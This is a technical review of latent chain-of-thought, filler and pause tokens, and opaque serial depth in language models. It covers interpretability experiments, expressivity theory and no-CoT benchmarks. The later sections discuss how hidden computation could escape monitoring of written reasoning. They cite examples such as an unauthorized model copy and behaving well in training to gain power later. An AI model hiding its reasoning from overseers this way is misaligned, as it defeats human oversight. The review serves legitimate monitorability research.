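To see where the model uses this state, Liang and Pan doubled one input, which in the example would change the 3 to a 6 and the 22 to a 43. They then patched in hidden states from the original run. Patching at the marker just before the thoughts restored up to 100% of the correct answers, compared with about 80% at the first thought and about 70% at the second. Patching at later thoughts restored none.

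In one further test, they swapped in a state from another problem with the same last input but a different middle state. In another, they blocked the answer position from reading the markers and all but one of the thoughts.

| Position | Swaps that produced the other problem's answer | Accuracy when only this position was readable |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the thoughts | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
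| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 3 | – | 94% |
| Thought 4 | – | 80% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |

The middle state can be decoded from the late thoughts, but changing those thoughts has no effect on the answer. The model can use the information in them, since it could still answer 47% of the problems when it could read only the fifth thought, but it normally seems to rely on earlier copies of the state. Changing an early thought also affects all the thoughts computed from it. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) defines an intervention to include both the replaced thought and every change that follows from it.

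The results for the marker suggest that the extra depth does little here. The model processes the marker before it has fed back any state, and probes could already read the middle state there after layer 2. The last input bypasses the thoughts. When Liang and Pan changed it, patches at the thoughts restored none of the answers, but a patch at the answer position restored all of them. The model therefore seems to do one multiplication before its first thought and the other after its last, and to use the thoughts mostly to store a result in between.

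Three-hop problems have two intermediate states. In most training runs, the first appeared in the early thoughts and the second near the marker that ends the thoughts, as expected from a step-by-step calculation. In some runs, only the second appeared.

### Why the early states disappear

In problems with four or more hops, usually only the last one or two intermediate states could be decoded. In a seven-hop problem, for instance, the sixth state appeared in the early thoughts and the seventh in the later ones, but the first five did not. The pattern was the same with 31 hops.

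Liang and Pan attribute this to information that the task itself destroys. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 sends both 3 and 8 to 30. In fact, it sends ten different states to each possible result, so only five results remain. After such an input, the model doesn't need to know which of the ten states it came from. In general, multiplying by $x$ modulo $m$ merges the states in groups of

$$d = \gcd(x, m),$$

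the greatest common divisor of $x$ and $m$. With modulus 50, 29 of the 49 possible inputs merge some states. With a prime modulus none do, because every input is smaller than the modulus and shares no factor with it. The final answer then depends on the entire history.

With modulus 41, even the last intermediate state could no longer be decoded from the thoughts, and accuracy also fell. The table gives results for three-layer models on problems with 1 to 32 inputs.

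| Modulus | Direct answer | CODI | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 5.4% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 46 | 5.9% | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| 47 (prime) | 2.1% | 8.3% | 90.9% |
| 48 | 45.6% | 91.1% | 100% |
| 50 | 25.8% | 44.0% | 100% |

The scores for prime moduli are very low. If the test had equally many problems of each length, a model that solved only those with one or two inputs and guessed the rest would get 8.5% with modulus 41 and 8.2% with modulus 47. (With a third prime, 43, written steps themselves reached only 28.7%, so training must have gone wrong there for another reason.)

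CODI's performance depends more on how much information the inputs destroy than on whether the modulus is prime. With modulus 46, about half of the inputs merge states, yet CODI did poorly. Nearly all of these inputs are even, and an even input removes only the information about whether the state was odd or even. That leaves 23 possibilities, which further even inputs don't reduce. With modulus 48, which has many small factors, the inputs erase information about earlier states much faster, and CODI did well.

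Liang and Pan confirmed their account on a task without arithmetic. The model applied functions from a fixed list to one of 50 states, and they chose how many of the functions merged states. On short problems, the intermediate states appeared in order. On longer ones, only the last did, and even that disappeared when no function merged states.

### Tests that replace the thoughts

If a model calculates with its thoughts, changing them should change its answers. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) disturbed the hidden states of Coconut's thoughts and of ordinary written steps. Disturbing the thoughts hardly affected the answers, although disturbing the written steps did. On the knowledge test MMLU and on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, Coconut relied on accidental patterns in the datasets, so its scores overstated how well it reasoned.

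However, neither dataset requires a long calculation. A model that can answer from memory or from a pattern has little need for its continuous thoughts, so the results don't show what Coconut does when a problem needs more depth than one pass provides.

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 12,002 chess positions with written explanations, then replaced the explanations with continuous thoughts one part at a time. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it examples to copy, then raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61% but did not improve the quality of the moves. For a model that wrote its reasoning, the share of legal moves was 52%.

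The model did equally well when Kshirsagar replaced its thoughts with one fixed vector or with random noise of the same size. Removing the thoughts lowered performance slightly. Only vectors of exact zeros caused a large drop, cutting legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it. A zero vector is unlike any input from training, so this drop doesn't show that the model needs the content of its thoughts. Kshirsagar concludes that training with thoughts mainly improved the model's weights. The ProsQA results fit this explanation, because GPT-2 kept nearly all of Coconut's gain without any thoughts. But checking whether a chess move is legal may take few dependent steps, so a model may gain little from using extra passes on this task too.

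Models that reason about images give similar results. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four designs and found that each kept roughly the same accuracy when its thoughts were replaced with at least one kind of uninformative substitute. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026), giving a model the same vector for every thought on every problem hardly changed its answers. The continuous model in *CALR* (2026) needed its thoughts to be present, but thoughts from a different problem also worked.

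### Giving each hidden step its own target

Coconut and CODI learn mostly from what comes after the thoughts. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) instead train every step on a known intermediate result. Their model reasons while it reads the question. Suppose a coin starts on heads, Alice flips it and then Bob flips it. After the words about Alice, a small one-layer network takes the hidden states from a deep layer and produces the word "tails". A second small network turns this word into vectors, which the model adds to the next few tokens at an early layer.

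The result therefore returns to the early layers, as in Coconut, but it first passes through words, which people can read even though they never become part of the model's text. Training is also much faster because the correct result for each step is known in advance, so the model can train on all the steps in parallel. With ten steps, training Coconut's way took about ten times as long.

The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5 1.5B. The first set of two-hop questions uses facts the model learned during fine-tuning, and the second uses facts it had learned before fine-tuning.

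| Method | School math | Two hops, learned facts | Two hops, known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 34.1% | 33.5% | 31.9% |
| Gradual deletion | 34.0% | 28.8% | 36.3% |
| Coconut | 32.7% | 33.7% | 32.6% |
| Thinking States | 42.2% | 54.9% | 43.1% |
| Written steps | 60.5% | 54.8% | 43.1% |

Thinking States matched written steps on the factual questions but not on math. One reason is that the question often comes only at the end of a math problem. In one example, a building has 15 floors with 8 units each, and three quarters of the units are occupied. The model calculated the total number of empty units, 30, but the correct answer was the number per floor, 2. Putting the question first raised accuracy on math from 42.2% to 48.7% without further training.

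Thinking States did best at tracking a changing state. Amos and colleagues trained models on problems with up to 10 flips and tested them on problems with 10 to 100. The Thinking States model got 98.4% right, while a model that wrote out its steps got 12.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. As in the automaton experiments, writing the steps didn't guarantee that a model could handle inputs longer than those it was trained on.

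Hsu and Yao (2026), in *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, guide each hidden step without telling the model what it should contain. Their system changes the hidden state up to three times before the model answers, and rewards each change by

$$r_t = \log P(y^* \mid x, h_{t+1}) - \log P(y^* \mid x, h_t) - c,$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer and $c$ a small cost for each step. A change earns a reward if it makes the correct answer sufficiently more likely. But small added networks choose the changes, and the state doesn't go through the language model's layers again between them, so this adds far less depth than a continuous thought.

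### How much of the extra depth models use

If a model uses each pass for another step, more thoughts should help when a problem has more steps. Results on school math partly support this. Hao and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as they increased the number of thoughts per written step from zero to two. With CODI, accuracy peaked at six thoughts and then fell. Shen and colleagues point out that most of these problems don't need more steps, and that longer sequences are harder to train. The error signals come only from the end of the sequence and must pass back through every thought to reach the first.

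Amos and colleagues found clearer signs that a model can use the added depth when every step has a target. They varied the layer from which Thinking States takes its results but always returned them near the bottom. The model did better at math as the loop included more layers, and the longest loop scored nearly 20 percentage points higher than the shortest. Coconut, whose thoughts have no such targets, did no better on the same math problems than answering directly.

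On long chains of dependent steps, CODI leaves most of its depth unused. Liang and Pan varied the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 on 31-hop problems, but the model tracked only the last one or two intermediate states. With 20 thoughts, a three-layer model can pass information through 63 layers in sequence, or about two per hop, which is as many as the iteration head needs for each update. A three-layer model that wrote out its intermediate states solved these problems perfectly.

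## Extra tokens that carry no content

A written reasoning step gives a model another round of computation and an intermediate result to use in that round. Filler tokens add computation without the result, so researchers can use them to test whether a model needs the result or just the extra computation, as in the Coconut experiments.

### More positions, the same number of layers

If a program adds a row of dots to a prompt before the model starts, the model processes the dots and the question together in one pass. Each dot has its own hidden state at every layer, which can collect information from the question and earlier dots. But the first layer always receives the same dots, regardless of what the model has computed. By the path argument, the longest chain of computation therefore still ends at the last layer, however many dots there are.

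Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, make this comparison for a model with $L$ layers, a prompt of $K$ tokens and $M$ extra tokens:

| Extra tokens | Positions working in parallel at each layer | Longest chain, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $K$ | $L$ |
| Filler | $K+M$ | $L$ |
| Written steps | $K+M$ | About $M \cdot L$ |

The chain gets no longer if the model writes the dots itself, because the sampled token is the same whatever the hidden state contains. (A model that chose how many dots to write could pass on a little information that way.)

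Suppose the six-layer model from the first section, which needs two layers per operation, is given two lists of eight numbers. The last token of the prompt specifies how to pair them, and the model has to add up the eight products. It can't start multiplying before that token. If one position can do only one operation at a time, six layers allow three operations there, which is far too few. If eight dots follow the prompt, each dot can compute one product in layers 1 and 2, and the last position can add the products in layers 3 and 4. The same four layers would be enough for eighty products if there were eighty dots.

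If the model follows the lines from E=8 to A=B−1 in order, adding dots doesn't get it any further. The computation at every dot reaches B in layer 6, so a hundred dots produce a hundred copies of B=10. Dots could still make a shortcut easier, because a model that adds the numbers in pairs needs somewhere to store the separate partial sums.

### Small models trained to use dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on two parallelizable tasks. In the first, 3SUM, the model reads a list of short digit strings and decides whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

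A list of 12 strings has 66 pairs, and each pair can be checked without the result for any other. At each dot, the model can add one pair in one layer and search for a third string that cancels the sum in the next layer. At the last position, it then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot.

In the second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts the pairs that add up to zero. A random shift changes every digit, and only the last input token identifies the shift, so the model can't count the pairs while it reads the input. The filler repeats the shifted input, with a dot after each item.

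| Task | No extra tokens | Filler | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, 12 strings | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 2SUM-Transform | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% |

The 66% accuracy is close to chance, even though the models without dots trained for five times as many epochs. With only six strings, the model could learn 3SUM with or without dots.

Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. In the successful runs, half of the training examples had filler and the other half had written steps that listed the sums of the pairs. Models trained only on filler examples reached about 71% on lists of 14 strings, no better than models without dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried training with written steps in which later calculations depended on earlier results. In eight of nine runs, the model did no better with dots than without, and in the ninth it did almost as well without them.

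To check whether the dots held anything useful, the researchers froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original 184, or about 110. This makes sense because a list of 14 strings has 91 pairs. On an easier version that a model could solve without dots, 2% of them were enough. The hidden states at the dots therefore contained computation that was useful for the answer, though the test doesn't identify which pair each dot handled.

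### Pause tokens in pretraining

A year earlier, Goyal and colleagues had tested the idea on ordinary language tasks. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on web text in which a pause token took up 10% of the positions. During fine-tuning and testing, they put 10 or 50 pause tokens after each question and ignored the model's output until the last pause token.

This model did better than an ordinary one on eight of nine tasks. The largest gain was 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Extra width would explain this difference, because a model can examine many parts of a passage side by side, while a math problem often needs steps that depend on earlier ones. But the model was very weak at math to begin with, which could also explain the small gain. The comparison slightly favors the pauses,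 because the researchers tested two numbers of pause tokens and reported whichever worked better.

When the pause tokens appeared only in fine-tuning, about five tasks improved, by smaller amounts, and performance on GSM8K got worse. Adding periods to an ordinary model's prompts did not help.

### What padding can and cannot add

Theorists call such blank tokens padding. London and Kanade (2025) show in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* how a transformer can use them to simulate a Boolean circuit. Each gate and each wire has its own blank token, and every two transformer layers compute one layer of gates.

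Li and colleagues' construction also uses one token per gate, but it needs only two layers because the model writes each gate's output. With padding instead, a chain of 1,000 gates would need 2,000 layers.

The table shows what a fixed number of layers can compute if the amount of padding can grow as any fixed power of the input length $n$.

| Bits per number | Without padding | With padding |
|---|---|---|
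| Fixed | Less than AC0 | Exactly AC0 |
| About $\log n$ | At most TC0 | Exactly TC0 |

With fixed precision, padding provably lets a transformer solve more problems, because some problems in AC0 require larger circuits than an unpadded model can simulate. This proof allows different weights for each input length. With $\log n$ bits of precision, nobody has proved that padding helps, since an unpadded model might already be able to solve every problem in TC0.

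Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) also arrived at TC0 in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, using a slightly idealized transformer. They express a problem as a logical formula and assign a blank token to each combination of values its variables can take, so a formula with $k$ variables needs about $n^k$ blank tokens. The obvious formula for 3SUM has three variables, so 12 strings need 1,728 tokens. The small models solved it with roughly $n^2$ dots because attention can search for the third string.

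Padding therefore can't take a model beyond TC0. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, composing arbitrarily long lists of permutations of five objects takes more depth than a fixed stack of layers provides, even with polynomially many dots. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a padded transformer that also repeats a block of layers about $(\log n)^d$ times can solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$, which allows circuits of that depth. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that numerical precision and depth largely determine what padded models can compute, and that these exact results hold under other design changes.

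Training may not find these solutions, as London and Kanade saw when they taught two-layer transformers parity. They gave a model as many pause tokens as the string had bits and trained the $j$-th one to output $t_j$, which is 1 if the string contains at least $j$ ones and 0 otherwise. The parity is then

$$t_1 - t_2 + t_3 - t_4 + \dots$$

For a string with three ones, this gives 1−1+1=1. All the comparisons can happen at once.

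Without pause tokens, accuracy fell to chance by the time strings reached 100 bits. Letting every token attend to the whole string, including later tokens, kept accuracy almost perfect up to about 200 bits, and pause tokens did better still. Part of their benefit probably comes from their position after the string, where every pause token can attend to all of it. In an ordinary transformer, only the last token of the string can do this. No model learned the task from the final answers alone.

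### Recent models gain without special training

Pfau and colleagues cite two evaluations from 2023 in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when answering directly. But in late 2025, Greenblatt found that recent frontier models did better at math with filler tokens, without being trained to use them, and that repeating the problem also helped.

A repeated problem has meaning, but like a row of dots it contains no results. The tokens of the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, so if the question comes last, the model can process every number again after the question has appeared. The filler in 2SUM-Transform allowed the same thing. The copy is also fixed in advance, so it adds no serial depth.

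Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with filler (the numbers from 1 to 100) but not with repeated problems. The models saw ten examples in the same format and then had to answer immediately. The tasks were arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and multiplication of two four-digit numbers. The table shows eight of the models.

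| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, with filler | Multiplication | Multiplication, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
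| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Users can't write the start of the reply for the models marked with an asterisk. This may have biased those models' scores, including the 30-point gain for Opus 4.6.

None of the seven open-weight models in the study improved noticeably on arithmetic, but four did on multiplication. This would fit the extra tokens adding width, because the digit products in a multiplication are independent, while a model has to work through a nested calculation from the inside out. But the Claude models and Gemini also improved on arithmetic. They may already have had enough layers for these problems and lacked space to compute the separate parts.

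A higher score doesn't prove that a model uses the filler positions to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, so the model could not compute anything about the question at those positions. Qwen3-235B still improved on multiplication in prompts without examples. The gain may have come from changes in the positions of tokens or in how the model spread its attention. Filler can also lower scores. With lists of animals or colors as filler, Qwen3.5-397B fell from about 90% to almost zero on multiplication because it stopped giving short answers.

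### Intermediate results at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues provide better evidence that models can calculate at these positions. Besides asking for the last letter of a recalled name, they tested two kinds of addition with recalled numbers and a small system of equations. The figures with filler are for filler lengths that worked well.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | With filler | Kimi K2 | With filler |
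|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add a given one | 54% | 72% | – | – |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Last letter of a recalled name | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected if the computation at the filler positions depends on the question. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two recalled numbers, the logit lens showed the first number at the early filler dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both numbers usually appeared but the sum did not.

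The researchers then used activation patching to copy the model's activations at the dots from its run on one question into its run on another. Both questions required the same addition, but to different recalled numbers. With 100 dots, this typically raised the first question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore influence the answer, although the model also relies on other positions.

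Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations that must be solved in sequence, but this does not seem to contradict the path argument. In one example, ab is 51, da is 2ab−21, and the question asks for 3da−79, so the model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and 164 in turn. Without filler, the logit lens already found these values in order across the layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of depth, spread over the dots. The chain already fit into one pass, so the dots seem to have made it more reliable without making it longer. When the model wrote its steps, by contrast, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison is visual and covers a single task.

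### Why the content of written steps still matters

The experiments suggest that the content of written steps matters, though some readers take the success of dots to mean that the steps help only by adding computation. The small models learned to use dots on 3SUM only with the help of written steps that had the right content, even though 3SUM has a solution whose parts don't depend on one another. On A5, where each result depends on the one before, accuracy fell to chance when He and colleagues replaced the written steps with filler. Baherwani and colleagues note that the gains from filler are small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems.

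The success of filler dots shows that the text at a position can be unrelated to the computation there. A model could write an ordinary sentence while using its hidden states to compare dozens of pairs. Filler doesn't lengthen the chain of serial steps, so Korbak and colleagues' argument that long serial reasoning has to pass through text still holds. But someone who reads only the text could miss a lot of parallel computation.

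Hidden states can reveal some of the computation that a model does at filler tokens. Brauer and colleagues collected the 50 tokens that the logit lens found most strongly at the filler positions and asked another language model what the first one was calculating. Its two best guesses included the right intermediate values in 82% to 94% of the problems that the first model had solved. Each of these values was a single number or name, which is easier to recognize than a plan or a goal. The method also requires access to the hidden states, so outside researchers can't use it on closed models such as Claude or Gemini.

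## How much serial work current models can do in one pass

Filler tokens add parallel computation but not serial steps, so the number of layers still limits how many dependent steps a model can do without writing any of them down. Counting layers measures this limit imprecisely, because designers can split or merge layers and some layers do more sequential work than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations instead. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of these operations between two points that people can read, such as written tokens.

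### Counting elementary operations

The method treats a neural network as a circuit whose wires carry numbers. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function such as relu to one number. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function $f$:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P}\ \mathrm{Length}(P).$$

Here $C$ is a circuit that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through it from an input to an output. The circuit's size can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. Without this limit, a table listing the output for every possible input could count as a shallow circuit.

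To apply this measure to a whole system, researchers mark the points that count as readable and end each path when it reaches one. In an ordinary language model, every token is readable, so the measure covers a single forward pass no matter how long the text is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate how to count serial steps with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Adding four numbers takes two rounds because a gate can add only two numbers at a time.

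| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | relu | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |

The total is 9, which is only an upper bound. The output depends on a single number, and the definition accepts any function of one number as a gate if it consists of well-behaved pieces, so strictly speaking, one gate could replace the whole network. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large model is probably impractical, so the researchers count the operations in the circuit that the model's design implies.

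### Bounds for real models

They did this by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. In the formulas, $T$ is the number of tokens in the context.

| Model | Upper bound | At the maximum context length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370+8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036+10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482+16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11322+20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

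A longer context adds very little serial work. For the 27B model, the formula gives 11,522 serial operations at 1,024 tokens and 11,662 at 131,072 tokens. That increase in length is seven doublings, each of which adds 20 operations. Attention has to add up contributions from more tokens, but it can add pairs in parallel, so doubling the number of tokens adds only one round to each sum.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes such bounds in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, because it misses some ways to make the circuit shallower. The program gave a depth of 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the feedforward networks. This comparison is loose, since the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens.

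Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a variant in 2026 that it hopes companies will report. Its gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can often do the work of several. This lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954:

$$22\times 73 + 4\times 79 + 32 = 1954.$$

The model has 22 layers that attend only to the latest 512 tokens and 4 that attend to the whole context. The last 32 operations choose the next token.

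These operations are very small, and a reasoning step takes many of them. Most of the 73 operations in a layer go into adding up long lists of numbers. For example, each number in an attention query is a sum of 1,152 products, which takes ten operations in sequence to add up. Gemma 2 2B, which also has 26 layers, finished a three-digit addition only in the last third of its layers.

### How fast depth has grown

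Redwood found no depth above 17,000, on its measure, among open models with a written chain of thought. The depths of closed models are not public, but Redwood would be surprised if any were more than twice that.

In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. The Gemma models show a similar pattern, as the 27B model has 27 times as many parameters as the 1B model but only 2.6 times the depth. Redwood estimates that if training compute keeps growing fivefold per year, depth will grow by about 22% per year and double in three to four years. Developers have mostly added serial computation by having models write more tokens.

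Two recent open models have unusually high depth for their number of layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two long normalization routines in each of its 61 layers, which together add 12,200 operations. But each routine handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't do reasoning. Redwood considers counting these operations a flaw in its depth measure. Kimi K3 is deeper because some of its layers pass a hidden state from token to token, which Redwood regards as a moderate concern.

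### What written steps add on ordinary benchmarks

A depth bound doesn't show how much of the available depth a model uses, so researchers also test models without written steps. Kurtulush's experiments compare direct answers with written reasoning on three models from 2024. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of direct answers, then the accuracy with written steps.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
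|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 13.8% / 73.6% | 23.1% / 91.1% | 39.9% / 93.8% |
| MATH (competition math) | 4.7% / 63.3% | 16.8% / 84.3% | 31.9% / 87.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.8% / 71.3% | 74.1% / 78.7% | 82.0% / 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 82.2% / 85.5% | 90.5% / 90.5% | 94.5% / 95.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 51.8% / 61.0% | 74.4% / 45.7% | 62.2% / 85.4% |

Depth alone may not explain the contrast between the math and knowledge scores. The benchmarks differ in many other ways, and the models may have memorized some of the MMLU and ARC questions in training. Comparing questions within a benchmark avoids some of these problems. Kurtulush found that the accuracy of direct answers fell steadily as questions required more dependent steps, while accuracy with written steps hardly changed.

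The small gain on MMLU may also come from math. Kurtulush cites a 2025 analysis by Sprague and colleagues, who traced 95% of the benefit of written steps on MMLU to questions where the text or the model's response contained an equals sign.

The programming results are harder to interpret. With written reasoning, Qwen 2.5 7B lost almost 29 points, while the 32B model gained 23. The direct condition also allowed 256 tokens of code, which can itself record intermediate steps. On the other benchmarks, direct answers were limited to 32 or 64 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning but doesn't confine the model to one forward pass. The study is a single-author preprint, and its results for small models from 2024 are weak evidence of how well current models answer directly.

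### Direct answers from recent models

In late 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that, without written steps, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 45% of a set of relatively easy competition math problems, and 51% with filler tokens.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) tested OpenAI's Astra on 37 benchmarks, most of which need only a one-token answer. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, with an average gain of 19.5 points. The name of one benchmark, "ryan_math", suggests that it uses Ryan Greenblatt's competition problems. The table shows accuracy without written steps on some of the benchmarks.

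| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 39% | 77% |
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Predicting the results of program tests | 54% | 98% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3% | 15% |

GPT-6 Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without error. In separate tests of questions with two or more steps, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* put Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol.

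The time-horizon study tried to summarize Astra's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The earlier estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under 1 minute to 62 minutes.

The same method gave 2.5 hours for Astra, but the fit was poor. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite has few long tasks that it fails. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks where Astra's scores hardly varied, they got 9 minutes. They guess that the true figure is 15 to 40 minutes.

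In the discussion of the results, one reader objected that the data don't support a score of zero on tasks longer than two hours. Astra's success depends more on the type of task than on its length, so it might solve about half of new tasks that take people two to four hours. If so, a single time horizon is a poor summary of its ability.

The imaginary benchmarks change the estimate less for tasks that Astra solves 80% of the time. It was 1 minute without them and 1.5 minutes with them, though the uncertainty range still runs from a few seconds to several minutes.

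A time horizon doesn't measure serial depth either, because a person may spend an hour checking one by one possibilities that a model can check in parallel, or working out something that the model remembers. Astra's weak results on Sudoku and KenKen could reflect a limit on serial steps, since filling in one cell often determines what can go in the next. But the model must keep track of an entire grid too, which could also explain the low scores.

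*nocot-bench* fits a single ability score to a model's results on 25 sets of generated problems, including arithmetic chains, Sudoku and shortest paths, with 76 levels of difficulty. It does not use estimates of human working time. Developers also treat this ability as relevant to safety. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview assesses the model's capabilities in opaque reasoning and secret keeping.

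### When long reasoning has to pass through text

These abilities matter for Korbak and colleagues' argument that sufficiently long serial reasoning has to pass through written text. The argument includes no threshold for how long a task must be, and a model that can do more in one pass can hide its reasoning on longer tasks. Redwood gives examples of harmful tasks that probably require a lot of serial reasoning, such as starting an unauthorized copy of a model inside a company and behaving well in training to gain power later. A model could compare many plans in parallel, but developing a single plan takes steps that build on one another.

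The argument also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect written reasoning to be readable mainly because models learn to write by imitating people. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to the right answer, whether or not people can follow it, so more of this training could make the text less readable. Redwood's measure counts ordinary tokens as readable even if training has garbled the text, so that companies can calculate the depth before they train a model.

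### Designs that allow longer hidden chains

Some designs weaken the argument by giving hidden results another way back to earlier layers. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the size of the hidden state, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the context. For looped designs, $L$ is the number of layers in the repeated block.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log T+\log D)$ |
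| Recurrent layers | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Layers looped $R$ times per token | $RL(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Looped layers that share $s$ cache slots, over $N$ written tokens | About $N(R-s)L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| $N$ continuous thoughts | $NL(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Opaque memory | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

If Gemma 3 27B used 1,000 continuous thoughts, its bound would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million. This assumes that people can't read the thoughts, but methods such as the logit lens sometimes make them readable, as they did with CODI's intermediate results. Redwood applies the same rule to models that reason in newly invented tokens unrelated to human language.

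Running all of Gemma 3 27B's layers twice for each token would give a bound of about 23,000. Looping layers this way doesn't always make a model deeper than existing ones, since running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 separate layers. The concern is that developers can easily add more loops, and Redwood notes that doubling the depth this way would equal years of growth at the current rate.

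**Shared key-value caches.** A transformer keeps the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens in a key-value cache. A looped model can save memory by using fewer cache slots than loops. Suppose it runs a block ten times per token but has only five slots, so loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. When the model generates the next token, loop 1 can read what loop 6 stored for the previous token. Five more loops then run before loop 6 stores a result that the following token can use.

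| Token | Reads from the previous token in | Passes its result on in | Loops added to the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Loop 6 | – |
| 2 | Loop 1 | Loop 6 | 5 |
| 3 | Loop 1 | Loop 6 | 5 |
| 101 | Loop 1 | Loop 6 | 5 |

By token 101, the chain has grown by 500 loops, although no token went through more than ten. The written text could be unrelated to this computation. A limit on loops per token therefore doesn't always limit the hidden depth of a longer text. The same is true of the transformer that Fan and colleagues modified in 2020 so that every layer could read deep states from earlier tokens.

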